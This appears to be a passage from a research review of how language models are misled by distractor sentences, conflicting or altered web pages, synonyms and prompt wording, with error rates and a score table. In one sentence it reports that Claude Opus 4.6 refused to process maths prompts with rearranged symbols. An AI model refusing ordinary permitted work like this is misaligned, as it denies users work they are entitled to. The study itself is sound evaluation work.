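The first row shows that a model can answer a question correctly on its own but get it wrong when the prompt includes a statement about something else. The third row is closer to AddSentDiverse because the prompt also contains the right answer, and in that test the models were almost never misled.

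The order of the statements had a large effect when one was false. The models chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time when the false statement came first and 3.9% of the time when the right one did. For statements about something else, the rates were 1.4% and 0.5%. The first statement was also the nearest to the question, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being first from the effect of being near the question.

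This makes the faults in TextFlint's generator more serious for newer models, because the generator puts its distractor before the sentence with the answer. If 10% of its distractors were false statements about the right bridge and the rest were sound, then at the rates above, the faulty ones would mislead a model on 3.8% of all questions and the sound ones on 1.2%. About three quarters of the measured weakness would come from faulty distractors. These rates come from single sentences and from questions the models could already answer, so sound distractors in a long, unfamiliar passage would probably mislead models more often.

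In a separate task, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each statement applied to the question. The models correctly labelled only 62.4% of the statements about something else as not applicable. Even when a model labelled such a statement correctly, it chose the wrong answer to the question 20.3% of the time if that was the only statement it was given.

Adding a prompt instruction to use only applicable statements and otherwise decline to answer helped less than the error rate suggests. When the prompt contained only a statement about something else, wrong switches fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but right answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models mostly declined, as instructed. When the right statement was present, the instruction lowered the share of right answers from 98.8% to 93.8%.

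### Conflicting documents from a web search

Hu and colleagues tested stronger models on real web pages. To find out why GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong answers after a search, they reran each failed question with only the documents that contain the answer. If the model then answered correctly, they put the other documents back and counted a new failure as distraction. Distraction was the main cause of the two models' errors, ahead of failures to find the right page.

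They then gave three reasoning models fixed sets of documents with progressively worse distractors. One kind was outdated. Another answered a slightly different question, for example about the United States when the question was about the whole world. For the last two conditions, they also added old pages with new dates and copies of correct pages with a name changed. The scores are percentages of right answers:

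| Documents | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the answer | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| With outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| With altered pages as well, sources shown | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| The same, sources hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

With 144 questions, the standard error of each score is about four points. The loss from outdated pages could be due to chance for any one model, though all three lost a similar amount. The losses in the last two rows are far too large to be due to chance. With sources hidden, GPT-5.4-mini did no better than the 35.4% it scored on the same questions with no documents.

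Some of this loss may not be the models' fault. If one page names the right person, a copy names someone else and neither shows its source, even a careful reader may be unable to tell which is right. Two annotators checked 30 questions and found none where the distractors hid the right answer, but Hu and colleagues accept that some questions may be ambiguous. The row with off-target pages is a better guide to ordinary reading and the closest to AddSent. In that row, GPT-5.4-mini kept 79% of its score and Qwen3.8-27B kept 88%.

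Some models did better when they first filtered out pages they judged unreliable or irrelevant. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's score with altered pages and visible sources from 43.1 to 57.6, but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8 to 19.8.

### Synonyms, prompt wording and model versions

There is less recent work on synonyms. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) made 13 kinds of change to competition mathematics problems, many of them to the layout of the text. All the models handled changes of wording fairly well. Across all 13 kinds of change, GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused to process prompts with rearranged symbols, a problem unrelated to synonyms.

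Poor substitutions still make some test results unreliable. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) altered student answers before a language model graded them, and synonyms did more damage than typing errors or added words. Some of the synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the grader was right to mark those answers down. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses a safer method, in which a language model is told to rewrite each whole question, including those from SQuAD, without changing its meaning, and returns a list of every word it changed. A person can check this list far more easily than SwapSyn's output, but the rewrite could still change the answer to the question.

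Small changes to the prompt other than synonym substitution can also affect accuracy. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random words lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 6.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 22.3%. Polite wording did not help most models.

Companies also change their models without changing the name. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how well models apply rules with exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% on one part in March and 98.5% in April. Several other results did not repeat six weeks later with the same prompt. A gap of a few points between two prompted models is therefore weak evidence that they differ, unless the testers ran both at about the same time with the same prompts.

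The newest models with scores in these studies include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.8-27B. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by October 2026, to help write and check their questions, but did not test it. None of these studies ran AddSentDiverse or SwapSyn on GPT-5.4, so its small losses on logic and mathematics can't be compared with GPT-3.5's losses on SQuAD.
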